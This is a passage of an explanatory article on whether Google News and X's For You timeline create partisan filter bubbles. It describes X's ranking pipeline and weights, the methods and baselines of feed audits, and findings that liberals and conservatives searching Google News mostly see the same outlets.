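# Partisan filter bubbles on Google News and X: what audits of the feeds found, and whether personalisation polarises

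## What is a partisan filter bubble, and how do Google News and X choose what to show?

A partisan filter bubble supposedly forms when software infers a person's politics from their past behaviour and then shows them mostly news they agree with. The American activist Eli Pariser, a former director of the liberal campaign group MoveOn, coined the term "filter bubble" and set out the idea in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Google had begun to personalise search results for all its users at the end of 2009. Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill, and one got investment news while the other got news of the spill. He had also noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' posts.

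Pariser argued from such cases that each person would come to live alone in an information world they had not chosen to enter, unable to see what the software had left out. Citizens would then lose the shared facts that democratic argument needs. His evidence was thin, consisting of a few searches by friends and one man's Facebook feed, but the claim is specific enough to test.

To test for a filter bubble, researchers have to distinguish it from two older ideas, selective exposure and echo chambers. Maria, for example, votes Democratic, subscribes to a liberal newspaper and changes the channel when Fox News comes on. That is selective exposure, people's own tendency to choose sources that agree with them, and it requires no software. Her friends and the accounts she follows online share her politics, so she mostly hears her own side. That is an echo chamber, whether she built it herself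 or software helped. A filter bubble is narrower, and Maria is in one if a news site records her clicks on liberal outlets and, because of that record, stops showing her conservative articles it would otherwise have shown. Turning off personalisation would end the filter bubble, but it wouldn't stop her from avoiding Fox News.

In practice the ideas overlap. If Maria follows fifty Democrats on a social network and its software then recommends another, both her choices and the software have shaped what she sees. Measuring how much each contributed requires a controlled comparison.

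The public argument about bubbles also runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Feeds differ by the reader's politics: Maria and her Republican neighbour Tom open the same service and see different news.
2. A feed leans one way for everyone: Maria and Tom see much the same page, but outlets or politicians of one side dominate it.
3. Feeds change what people think: after some weeks with the feed, Maria's opinions, or her feelings about people like Tom, are different from what they would have been.

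Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. If Google News gave Maria and Tom an identical page of mostly liberal outlets, the second claim would be true and the first false, because there would be a slant but no bubble. Their feeds could also differ sharply without changing what either of them thinks. Pariser's premise about what software does is only the first claim, but his worry about democracy also depends on some version of the third.

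Researchers discussing the third claim most often have in mind affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. This differs from disagreement about policy, since two voters may hold similar views on taxes and still detest each other's party. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. If Maria gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 25, her score is 80 − 25 = 55. A five-point rise in the score can come from liking one's own side more or from liking the other side less, and the score alone doesn't show which. It is also not always clear whom people are rating. When asked about "Republicans", Maria may be thinking of politicians on television rather than of Tom.

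### The parts of Google News

Google News gathers articles from thousands of publishers, groups those that cover the same event, and links to them. Google says its software ranks them by factors including relevance to the topic, the prominence of the story, how authoritative the source is, how recent the article is, and the reader's location and language. Readers see the results in several places, some more personalised than others.

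Readers of the same country and language edition share the top stories, which Google presents as the main news of the moment. Maria and Tom, if they live in the same town, should therefore find the same events there. When Google rebuilt the service in 2018, it added "Full Coverage", a page that collects many outlets' articles on a single event. Google said it shows everyone the same page because people need shared information to have a debate.

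The "For you" section is the personalised part of Google News, so it is the natural place to look for a filter bubble. Readers deliberately give it some signals by following topics, places and outlets, hiding sources, and asking for more or fewer stories of a certain kind. Other signals come from whatever past activity on Google's services, including searches, their account settings let Google keep. None of these signals is a declaration of party, but software could still infer a good deal from them because the outlets people read correlate with how they vote.

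Search within Google News falls somewhere between the two. The results depend mostly on the search terms, the language and the country. If Maria searches for "abortion rights" and Tom searches for "pro-life", they will get different news simply because they typed different words.

In August 2025 Google introduced another setting, "preferred sources", for the "Top stories" box in ordinary Google Search, which many people use for news without opening Google News. Readers name outlets, and the box then shows those outlets' articles more often when they have published something fresh on the subject of the search. Publishers benefit from being chosen, so some ask readers to add them. Tom's Guide's October 2026 article *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, for example, had the prompt "Add us as a preferred source on Google" beside its sharing buttons. If Maria picks only liberal outlets, her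 box will tilt to the left, but this is selective exposure because she chose the outlets herself, whereas Pariser objected to filtering that nobody had asked for.

### How a post reaches the For You timeline

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, gives each user two main home feeds. The Following timeline shows only posts from accounts the user follows. The For You timeline, which is the default, adds posts from other accounts and uses a model to rank them all. X has published much of the code for this timeline, so its steps are easier to describe than Google's. Suppose Maria opens the app two hours after an account she does not follow posted an attack on her Democratic governor.

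The post first has to become a candidate. According to the documentation of X's code (X, 2026), a component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows (in-network posts), and another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the network for out-of-network posts. Phoenix turns Maria's history of likes, replies and other reactions into a list of numbers, turns every post into a list of the same length, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match hers. It retrieves the attack on the governor only if the post resembles things she has reacted to before. Much of any narrowing could therefore happen before the ranking begins. In the 2025 version of the system, this stage gathered some 1,700 posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen who traced posts through the code. X's description of that older system stated that about half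 the posts came from followed accounts.

Filters then remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts Maria has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or containing words she has muted. The remaining posts go to a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model by its sister company xAI. For each post, the model estimates the probability that Maria will react in each of the fifteen ways listed in the documentation from May 2026. Most are welcome reactions, such as liking, replying, reposting, watching a video or following the author, and four are unwelcome: pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

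A single score comes out of a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of reaction × predicted probability of reaction)

In August 2026, X published the weights it was using to rank posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The following calculation applies some of these weights to the post about Maria's governor, using invented probabilities.

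| Reaction | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0500 |
| Repost | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| Copied link | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | 0.0005 | −43.2 | −0.0216 |
| Report | 0.00002 | −234 | −0.0047 |
| Sum | | | 0.0687 |

The large negative weights are less drastic than they look, because each one multiplies the probability that a given viewer will react, not the number of people who have reacted. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a small weight on them would have no effect.

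Because Maria does not follow the author, the system multiplies the score by 0.75, which leaves about 0.052. It lowers the score further if the same author has another post higher up, and a later step reorders posts so that adjacent ones are less alike. The system then takes the highest-scoring posts, runs a last check for deleted, spam and violent posts, and inserts the advertisements.

This arithmetic does not include party. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning that engineers have written no rules about which subjects or authors suit which users, and that the model learns relevance from each user's history. So if Maria's feed favours Democrats, that is because she follows Democrats or because the model has learned that people with her history like what Democrats post. The arithmetic can also work against a bubble, because it counts an angry reply the same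 as a friendly one.

### Which version of X?

X has rebuilt the system behind its For You timeline more than once since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, so a study of the timeline describes the feed as it was when the researchers collected their data. X first released code for the system on 31 March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). According to the documentation, one reply was worth 27 likes, or 150 likes if the author of the post reacted to it. "Not interested" and similar feedback also had a high weight, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 code favoured subscribers who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for viewers who did not.

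Those multipliers no longer ran in the next major release, in September 2025. That release added labels from Grok, xAI's language model, which could mark a post as spam, violent or low in quality. Another label recorded the post's political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this, since no filter or ranking step uses the label. The code can, however, log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer receives, though this is switched off by default. The released code is better evidence of what the system can do than of which switches the company has turned on.

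Musk has said that ranking has been "purely AI" since November 2025, as Social Media Today reported. X published the code for the transformer-based system described above on 20 January 2026, in a new repository. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, noted that this release named the fifteen reactions but left out their weights. X published the weights on 13 August, in a release that made the published code some 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. In July, X fixed a fault that may have been filling the main feed with posts from accounts users did not follow, as MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported. Measurements of the share of such posts in the first half of 2026 may partly reflect that fault.

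In October 2026 Musk announced two more changes, one meant to improve predictions of how long a user will look at a post and the other to identify posts that people read from beginning to end. X did not explain when the new models would take effect or how much they would count relative to likes and replies, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). X has also kept changing the weights. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the changes by Mick, a user who follows every release, the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December, and X had added labels that may remove a post's credit for replies if it baits people into replying.

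## How do researchers measure what a feed shows?

Neither Google nor X publishes a record of what each user saw, so researchers have to collect one themselves. In an audit, they save the contents of several feeds under known conditions, label each item by its political leaning and compare the feeds. The choices they make at each step can change the result.

*WEIRD Audits?* (2024), a review of audit research, counted 87 papers that collected results without personalisation and 48 that collected personalised ones. If a program opens Google News in a clean browser every hour, researchers can learn whether the page leans left for everyone. To learn whether the page changes with a reader's politics, they need accounts with different politics, either artificial ones or those of real people.

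### Artificial accounts

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines a sock puppet as a computer program that impersonates a user to test an algorithm. Researchers create these artificial accounts to differ in one trait, keep everything else the same or let it vary at random, and save what each account receives.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, did this on X with 120 accounts around the 2024 US presidential election. They set up four groups of thirty:

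- Left-leaning accounts followed ten news outlets, seven moderately and three strongly left-leaning, together with Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and the accounts of the House and Senate Democrats.
- Right-leaning accounts followed the equivalent outlets and Republicans.
- Balanced accounts followed centre-left and centre-right outlets and both parties' presidential candidates.
- Neutral accounts followed nobody.

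The outlets were chosen at random from a chart by AllSides, a company that rates news sources from left to right. X makes new users choose at least three interests, so a program picked these and the accounts' dates of birth at random. From 2 October to 19 November, another program opened each account's For You timeline four times a day and saved 500 to 700 posts each time, for a total of 9.79 million.

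The groups differed systematically only in whom they followed, so that is the most likely cause of any consistent difference between their feeds. The partisan accounts did receive more content from their own side than the balanced accounts did. With real users, researchers could not rule out as many other explanations. Artificial accounts are also cheaper, because nobody has to recruit and pay volunteers (*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, 2023).

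The weakness of this audit is that its accounts, unlike real users, never liked, clicked on or replied to anything. Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid feedback loops, and partisan accounts might have reacted to posts in ways that made the groups hard to compare. But X ranks posts using a user's past reactions, and these accounts had none. The audit therefore measured how X responds to a list of follows, but not how Maria's feed would narrow or widen as she clicks on posts, which was Pariser's main worry. The partisan accounts also followed only news and politics, while Maria follows her sister and a football club too.

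Audits of Google need a different kind of history, made up of browsing and searches. Researchers can give each artificial reader a set of favourite websites, some of them partisan, and have it visit those sites and run a few searches every day. They then compare the results that different readers get.

On any platform, two accounts that behave identically will see different feeds, so researchers have to measure this noise before they can attribute a difference to personalisation. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts at the same time, with the same location and behaviour, and compared the hashtags on the videos each was shown. On average, a video from one feed and a video from the other had only 10% of their hashtags in common, compared with about 20% for two videos from the same feed.

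Platforms also try to remove bots. TikTok banned five of these accounts towards the end of the audit and another fifteen after it, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there. Mosnar and colleagues then used European privacy law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The viewing records were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. TikTok's software may never have used those actions, in which case the audit could not have measured their effect.

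### Real users

In a crowdsourced audit, volunteers let researchers see their own feeds, often by installing a browser extension that saves the pages they open. For *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (2018), Robertson, Jiang and colleagues recruited 187 people after Donald Trump's first inauguration, surveyed them, and collected their Google results pages through an extension. *More of the Same* crowdsourced search results from Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

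Unlike sock puppets, volunteers have existing profiles, browsing histories and technical device fingerprints (*Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, 2025). If Google has collected data on a volunteer for ten years, her results reflect those ten years of data.

Volunteers' own habits also make it hard to tell what caused a difference in their results. Suppose Maria's results contain more liberal outlets than Tom's. Google may have inferred her politics, but she may also have typed different words, lived in a different town or searched on a different day. A browser extension can remove some of these differences by running the same searches on every volunteer's computer at the same time, but it can't remove differences in whom people follow on X, which are partly a result of X's past recommendations.

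Researchers can rule out differences between volunteers by comparing two timelines from the same person. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used data that Smitha Milli and colleagues had gathered from 806 Americans in February 2023, including each person's ranked and chronological timelines at the same moment. A person's age, town and follows are the same for both timelines, so they can't explain why the two differ. However, Efstratiou and colleagues describe their study as an account of what users experienced, not a strict test of what the algorithm does beyond users' preferences. The ranked timeline already reflects a user's preferences, because the model learned from that user.

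The volunteers in that study were also unrepresentative, since 76.7% leaned left. To correct for this, the researchers paired each of the 188 right-leaning volunteers in their analysis with the left-leaning volunteer most similar in race, gender, age, education, income and reason for using Twitter. This balanced the two groups, but it couldn't account for people who would never let a researcher see their feed, and distrust of researchers may vary with politics.

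A hybrid design is meant to keep the advantages of both methods. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used one on YouTube, running pairs of bots in which one behaved like a particular real user and the other followed YouTube's recommendations at random. They used the difference between the two bots to estimate how much of a person's viewing comes from their own choices and how much from the software.

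### Experiments inside the platform

Platforms, unlike outsiders, can change the feeds of randomly chosen users. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), a team of Twitter staff and academics, studied one such experiment in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. It covered about two million users, some of whom Twitter had randomly assigned to a reverse-chronological timeline, which shows the newest posts first. With groups this large, random assignment makes people with and without the ranked timeline nearly identical on average in their politics, habits and the accounts they follow, so the researchers don't need to know these details about each user.

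Only the company can run this experiment, so it chooses the question and decides what to publish, and nobody else can repeat the test on the present version of X. The experiment also switches off the whole ranking system at once, so it measures only the combined effect of everything the system does. If people with the ranked timeline see more of one party, the model may have inferred their politics, or it may rank posts that provoke replies higher and one party may write more of them.

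### Compared with what?

Every audit needs a baseline, a feed that represents what people would have seen otherwise. Researchers have used three baselines on X, and each lets them answer a different question.

A chronological timeline shows what Maria would see if X just listed posts from the accounts she follows. Researchers can use it to study how ranking affects posts from accounts she has already chosen. It favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline. It also works only while X sorts the timeline by time, which it has not always done.

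There is no such baseline for posts from accounts that Maria doesn't follow, as Ye and colleagues point out. Suppose her For You timeline shows six posts in a week by a Republican commentator she has never followed. Her chronological timeline would contain none of them, however much X promoted the commentator, so a researcher calculating amplification would have to divide six by zero. A chronological list of every post by accounts she doesn't follow would not work as a baseline either, because no user ever sees such a list. Out-of-network posts made up between 55% and 63% of the timelines of the accounts that followed anyone, so more than half of the posts in those timelines had no baseline.

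Ye and colleagues therefore compared their partisan accounts with the balanced ones, which addresses the claim that feeds differ by the reader's politics. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of taking a side, because the balanced accounts followed no strongly partisan outlets and so the groups also differed in how extreme their sources were. Any bias towards one party that X applied equally to every feed would also largely cancel out, because it would appear in the balanced feeds too.

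Researchers use fresh profiles to look for a political lean that affects every user. The thirty accounts that followed nobody gave X almost no information, so any political content they received came from its defaults. But X did have three interests and an age for each account. Ye and colleagues chose these at random but acknowledge that they may still have influenced the feeds. A fresh profile also resembles a real user only on their first day.

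So "amplification" means something different in each design. If one audit finds that X amplifies an account by 50% and another finds 20%, they may have used different baselines.

### Which outlets are left and which are right?

Most audits of news label the outlet and not the article. Robertson and colleagues labelled websites by who shares them, using a large panel of Twitter users whose party they knew from voter registration records. Each score depends on the relative fractions of Republicans and Democrats who posted links to the site. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, a team that includes some of the same researchers, calculated such a score from a panel of more than 1.5 million people:

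slant = (r − d) / (r + d)

Here r is the number of Republicans who shared the site divided by the number of Republicans who shared any site, and d is the same fraction for Democrats. The score runs from −1, when only Democrats share the site, to +1, when only Republicans do.

Using fractions keeps the score from depending on how many members of each party are in the panel. Suppose a panel has 600,000 Democrats and 300,000 Republicans, and 6,000 of each share a certain site. Then d is 1% and r is 2%, so the score is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.02 + 0.01) = +0.33. In the actual data, cnn.com scores −0.132, so Democrats were about 1.3 times as likely as Republicans to share it.

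A score of zero means that equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared a site, not that the site is neutral, according to *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022). The formula also treats a Republican who posts a CNN article to mock it the same as one who recommends it.

A score of zero is also an unreliable midpoint, because the formula doesn't adjust for one party sharing more sites than the other. According to Yang and colleagues, Democrats shared 74.9 different sites on average and Republicans 54.5. If Democrats spread their extra sharing evenly over all sites, that alone would give every site a score of (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or about −0.16, which is further left than CNN's actual score. The scores are therefore safer for comparing two feeds than for concluding that one feed leans left.

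A more serious limit of outlet scores is that a single outlet publishes articles with different slants. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on expert ratings and used it to score about a million articles that some 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. They found that 70% of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. On Facebook, the gap between what Republicans and Democrats read was 53% larger when the researchers scored articles instead of outlets. If Google News sent one reader a newspaper's liberal columns and another reader its conservative ones, an audit using outlet scores would find no difference.

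Other researchers use ratings from organisations that judge content, but these have their own arbitrary boundaries. Huszár and colleagues used ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media, which scores outlets from −38.5 to 38.5. They divided the Ad Fontes scale into five bands, so an outlet at 5 counted as neutral and one at 6 as skewing right. It is sensible to repeat the analysis with several scales, as *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) did, to check whether the conclusion holds.

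### How much does a post's position count?

People see the top of a feed more often than the bottom, so many audits give higher items more weight. The choice of weights can determine the result. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) applied several assumptions about attention to search results that Robertson and colleagues had collected. Results for the searches "obamacare continue" and "medicare reform" could look partisan in either direction, depending on how quickly attention was assumed to fall from one result to the next.

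Ye and colleagues used an exponential curve. For a timeline of 500 posts, the weight of the post at rank r is

p(r) = 1.009 × e^(−0.0120r)

The researchers interpret a post's weight as the chance that a real user sees it. The top post has a weight of almost exactly 1. At rank 100 the weight is 1.009 × e^(−1.2), or about 0.30, and at rank 500 it is about 0.0025.

The researchers assumed this curve rather than measuring how people behave on X. They chose its numbers so that the top 20% of posts would receive 70% of the attention, based on research that found the top 20% of an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube get more than 70% of its views. But it is hard to see why the distribution of views among one account's videos should also describe how far people scroll. Someone who reads twenty posts and closes the app never sees the post at rank 100, so its weight for that person should be zero.

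The next step is to add up the weights for each account that appears in the feed:

E = 1,000 × (sum of the weights of the account's posts) / (number of posts in the feed)

If a commentator appears twice in a timeline of 500 posts, at ranks 1 and 100, the weights add up to about 1.30, so E = 1,000 × 1.30 / 500 = 2.6. Without weights, E would be 4.

The researchers then averaged E over the accounts in each group and compared the partisan average with the balanced one:

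amplification = ((E_partisan + 1) / (E_balanced + 1) − 1) × 100%

If the commentator's average is 9 in left-leaning feeds and 4 in balanced feeds, adding 1 to each average gives an amplification of (10 / 5 − 1) × 100% = 100%. Without the added 1s, it would be (9 / 4 − 1) × 100% = 125%.

Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a division by zero when an account never appears in the balanced feeds. It also keeps rarely seen accounts from producing extreme percentages. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, the plain ratio gives an increase of 100%, while the formula gives 9%. However, the result depends on the unit. If the researchers had counted appearances per 10,000 posts instead of per 1,000, the same commentator would have averages of 90 and 40, and an amplification of 122%. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing accounts within this audit, but they have no fixed meaning outside it.

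### Reading the code

All these methods infer what the software does from what comes out of it. Bekavac and Mayer instead read X's published code, in an audit that they released in November 2026. The 2025 version has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from beginning to end. They started from the finished timeline and followed each decision backwards to the components and data behind it, until they either reached an explanation or the trail left the published code. They sorted the components into four levels:

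| Level | What an outsider can find out | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | How the component behaves | The rule that removes posts more than 48 hours old |
| Parameter-dependent | What it does, but not how strongly | The multiplier for posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, which is 0.75 in the code unless X overrides it |
| Interface only | That it makes a decision and what signals it produces, but not how | The labels that Grok attaches to posts |
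| Opaque | Only that it exists | The internal list of "evergreen" posts, for which the code contains extra routes into the feed |

Most of the components that remove and rank posts were at the two least inspectable levels. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where running code depends on something that X did not publish, including the ranking model, Grok's instructions and the values of the 30 ranking weights. In the published code, these weights all default to zero, and X sets the real values separately while the system is running. Because a post's score is a weighted sum, running the code with its defaults would give every post a base score of zero.

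They also checked whether each component still had any effect. The release contained code from 2023 that the 2025 timeline no longer used. This code included 36 references to settings that the release didn't define, which looked like further omissions. Without this check, the researchers would have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned.

The audit covers the September 2025 release, not the rewritten system of January 2026, so the weights X disclosed in August 2026 don't fill the gap.

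Researchers could not determine whether X creates filter bubbles from its code alone, even if they had all of it. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* notes that discriminatory decisions are rarely written into a program and may instead emerge from machine learning. Code is more useful once an audit of real feeds has found a skew, because it can help researchers work out whether the skew arises when X gathers posts, when it ranks them, or elsewhere.

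### Why results expire

In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier audits of TikTok, one of them more than three and a half years old, to test how long audit findings last. The earlier researchers had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in the new audit watching a video had the strongest effect. The feeds of identical accounts had also become less alike, with similarity falling from 35% to about 10%. The work took roughly nine person-months, partly because the published programs were incomplete and TikTok kept changing the structure of its pages.

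Some of that change came from the method. The researchers found that a different measure of similarity could reverse a conclusion, and that small changes in how the accounts behaved also mattered. Some of the change may have come from the videos, since what people post varies from week to week. An audit during an election may therefore give a different result from one in a quiet month, even if the algorithm stays the same. To tell a change in the software from a change in the news, later researchers need the original audit program and a copy of every item it collected, which many teams do not release.

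Audits of X can go out of date especially quickly. Musk said in March 2023 that its algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, and the company has replaced the ranking system since Ye and colleagues collected their timelines in 2024. Researchers would have to run the accounts again to learn what the current model does.

Older work has become harder to repeat because platforms have restricted access to their data. The records behind the slant scores in *DomainDemo* end in April 2022, and Yang and colleagues say that losing access to Twitter's data makes their work difficult to replicate. Researchers who use these scores today assume that Democrats and Republicans still share the same outlets they did then.

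The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, is meant to reopen some of this access. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Bekavac and Mayer describe the provisions that matter for audits. Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, and they must give approved researchers the non-public data needed to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or public debate. The law does not mention source code, but it does not rule out requests for it. Large platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Auditors could use this feed as a further baseline by showing the same person the feed with and without profiling.

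In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking EU rules on researchers' access to data, the paid blue checkmark and X's archive of advertisements. None of the breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission approved X's plan to correct them in July 2026, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. X has six months, until January 2027, to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Musk is trying to have the fine overturned, and the US government has said it will join the case on his side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported. Even if X complies in full, the law gives researchers access to data for studying risks in the EU, so it is less helpful for comparing the feeds of American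 Democrats and Republicans.

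## Does Google News show liberals and conservatives different stories?

People on the left and right who type the same words into Google News mostly get the same outlets. Researchers found this in the United States in 2016 and 2019, in Britain in 2019 and in Australia in 2021 and 2022. By contrast, *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search* (Le, Maragh and colleagues, 2019) used artificial readers and found that their search results shifted towards the politics their browsing history suggested. These findings conflict less than they seem to. However, nearly all of this evidence concerns searches, and all of it predates Google News in its present form.

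### Same search, same outlets

In *Burst of the Filter Bubble?*, Haim, Graefe and Brosius (2018) ran two exploratory studies on the German edition of Google News. They created artificial users based on typical German media consumers and compared the news each one received. Google News took the users' interests from their settings in one study and learned them from their behaviour in the other. Learned interests had a small effect on the diversity of the content, but the researchers found no other support for the filter bubble. They tested only a few artificial users, who differed in interests such as business or sport rather than in party, so the result bears more on filter bubbles in general than on partisan ones.

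Efrat Nechushtai and Seth Lewis found that liberals and conservatives got "virtually identical news sources" from Google News, as they wrote in The Conversation. They had expected Google to use what it knew about the people in their study, which they published in full in 2019. Shortly before the 2016 presidential election, they recruited 168 people in six American states through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 41% called themselves liberal, 26% conservative, and the rest declared no affiliation. Each person signed in to their own Google account, searched Google News for Hillary Clinton and for Donald Trump, and reported the first five stories about each. They did this once after a presidential debate and again when there was little news.

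They then worked with Rodrigo Zamith on a larger audit, *More of the Same*, which came out in 2023 but uses searches from May 2019. Its 1,598 participants searched Google News, ordinary Google Search, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and reported the top three results from each. Each person used one of four search terms, and everyone with the same term searched on the same afternoon. For each term, the table lists the two outlets that reached the most people on Google News and the percentage of each political group that saw them.

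| Search term | Outlet | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crime | Fox News | 93.7% | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| crime | AZFamily | 73.0% | 76.9% | 80.3% |
| immigration | New York Times | 93.8% | 86.0% | 85.2% |
| immigration | Vanity Fair | 76.0% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| state Republicans | Washington Post | 93.7% | 92.8% | 80.7% |
| state Republicans | New York Times | 93.7% | 88.8% | 87.7% |
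| Trump | Politico | 79.0% | 74.8% | 72.9% |
| Trump | Vox | 76.0% | 80.3% | 71.2% |

Almost every liberal who searched for "crime" saw Fox News near the top, and most conservatives who searched for "immigration" saw the New York Times. The researchers classed results as highly homogeneous if all the groups shared at least three of their four most common outlets. This test is loose because an outlet could be in every group's top four while reaching 90% of liberals and only 40% of conservatives. The percentages are better evidence, and they are close for liberals and conservatives.

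Some of the remaining gaps are in the direction a weak filter bubble would produce. Conservatives were 13 points less likely than liberals to see the Washington Post, and when they searched for "Trump" they were 12 points less likely to see CNN. But conservatives who searched for "crime" were more likely than liberals to see NPR, the public radio network (75.4% against 69.5%). The groups were also small. Judging by the percentages, only 54 to 61 conservatives used each search term, so one person moves the figure by nearly two points. For an outlet that half of all readers see, chance could easily produce a gap of 15 points. Nearly everyone saw the Washington Post, and chance would not usually produce a 13-point gap for such an outlet, but this was the largest gap in about twenty comparisons. The researchers saw no pattern in the gaps and suggested that some people may have searched a little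 later or pasted a link into the wrong box.

The result for politics was the same on the other four services. Which service people used mattered much more than their politics. In searches for "crime", Facebook mostly returned a page called True Crime Daily, while Twitter mostly returned the Los Angeles Times. Location also mattered slightly more than political leaning. The Twitter results come from its search function, so they don't apply to its home timeline.

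One weakness of the audit is that the researchers could not check whether people signed in as asked. If many did not, Google would have had less information for personalising their results. An Australian project relied less on volunteers following instructions, because software ran the searches. *Assessing the Personalisation of Australian Google News Results* (Bruns, Obeid and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension that opened a window on each volunteer's computer every four hours and ran a fixed set of searches. Google could then personalise the results using whatever it associated with that person's browser. By November 2021 the volunteers had donated nearly 375 million results from Google News and three other Google services.

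In searches for "critical race theory", supporters of the conservative Coalition, the centrist Labor Party and the progressive Greens got almost the same ranking of outlets. In searches for "COVID", Coalition supporters' results differed somewhat, mainly by including more articles from the Guardian and the BBC, whereas a filter bubble would have given them more conservative outlets. These were preliminary, unadjusted figures for three search terms. Meese, Karim Obeid and colleagues (2024), in *Examining exposure diversity on Google News in Australia*, later analysed 20 terms from the project and found no personalisation by demographics or geography. The sample size is unclear, because the preliminary paper counted more than 1,000 users, but Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Polarisation via Search?*, wrote of several hundred volunteers, whose browsers ran the searches from September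 2021 to July 2022.

### A few outlets fill most of the page

The results were alike partly because so few outlets appeared in them. In the 2016 audit, the New York Times, CNN, Politico, the Washington Post and HuffPost accounted for 49% of all recommendations. *Google News and Machine Gatekeepers* was a British audit modelled on that one. On 20 March 2019, 78 people searched for four political terms and reported the first five articles for each. The Guardian, Sky News, BBC News, the Daily Express and the London Evening Standard supplied 52% of the results for the two main party leaders, Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn. Nine outlets supplied 75%, and all nine were established media organisations based in London.

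Nechushtai and Lewis traced this concentration to the criteria Google News uses to rank outlets. It favours those that do original reporting, publish a lot, respond quickly to events and have large staffs. These qualities don't depend on who is searching, so a ranking based on them will give Maria and Tom the same big newsrooms. Small partisan commentary sites on either side do badly because they publish little and do little original reporting.

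Popularity does not fully explain which outlets appear. The Daily Express and the Evening Standard were among the top five outlets in the British results, although neither was among Britain's most-read news sites. The British researchers suggest that these papers had invested more in search engine optimisation, which means writing and building pages so that they rank well, and that the Express used clickbait headlines. In Germany, Haim and colleagues found that Focus Online and Die Welt appeared too often for the size of their audiences, while widely read sites such as Bild.de and T-Online appeared too rarely.

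Local outlets rarely did well, and when one did, it was not necessarily local to the reader. AZFamily, in the table above, is the website of television stations in Phoenix, Arizona, but it reached about three quarters of the people who searched for "crime", who were spread across the United States. Google had evidently picked one story for the whole country instead of finding crime news near each reader.

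People shown the same news page may still read different stories. Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues point out that a common list can itself polarise people if its outlets are very far apart politically, because readers on every side will find something that supports what they already believe. If Google News showed a liberal and a conservative both the New York Times and Fox News, the liberal could open only the Times and the conservative only Fox. An audit of what Google shows could not detect this selective exposure.

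### Same outlets, different articles?

The American audits compared outlets, so they would have missed a filter bubble made of different articles from the same newspapers. The British researchers looked for this kind of bubble. Their 78 volunteers reported 1,546 links to 192 different articles. Two people coded each article as unfavourable (−1), balanced (0) or favourable (+1) towards the search term, and they agreed closely on a test set of 50. The researchers then averaged the scores of the articles each volunteer had seen.

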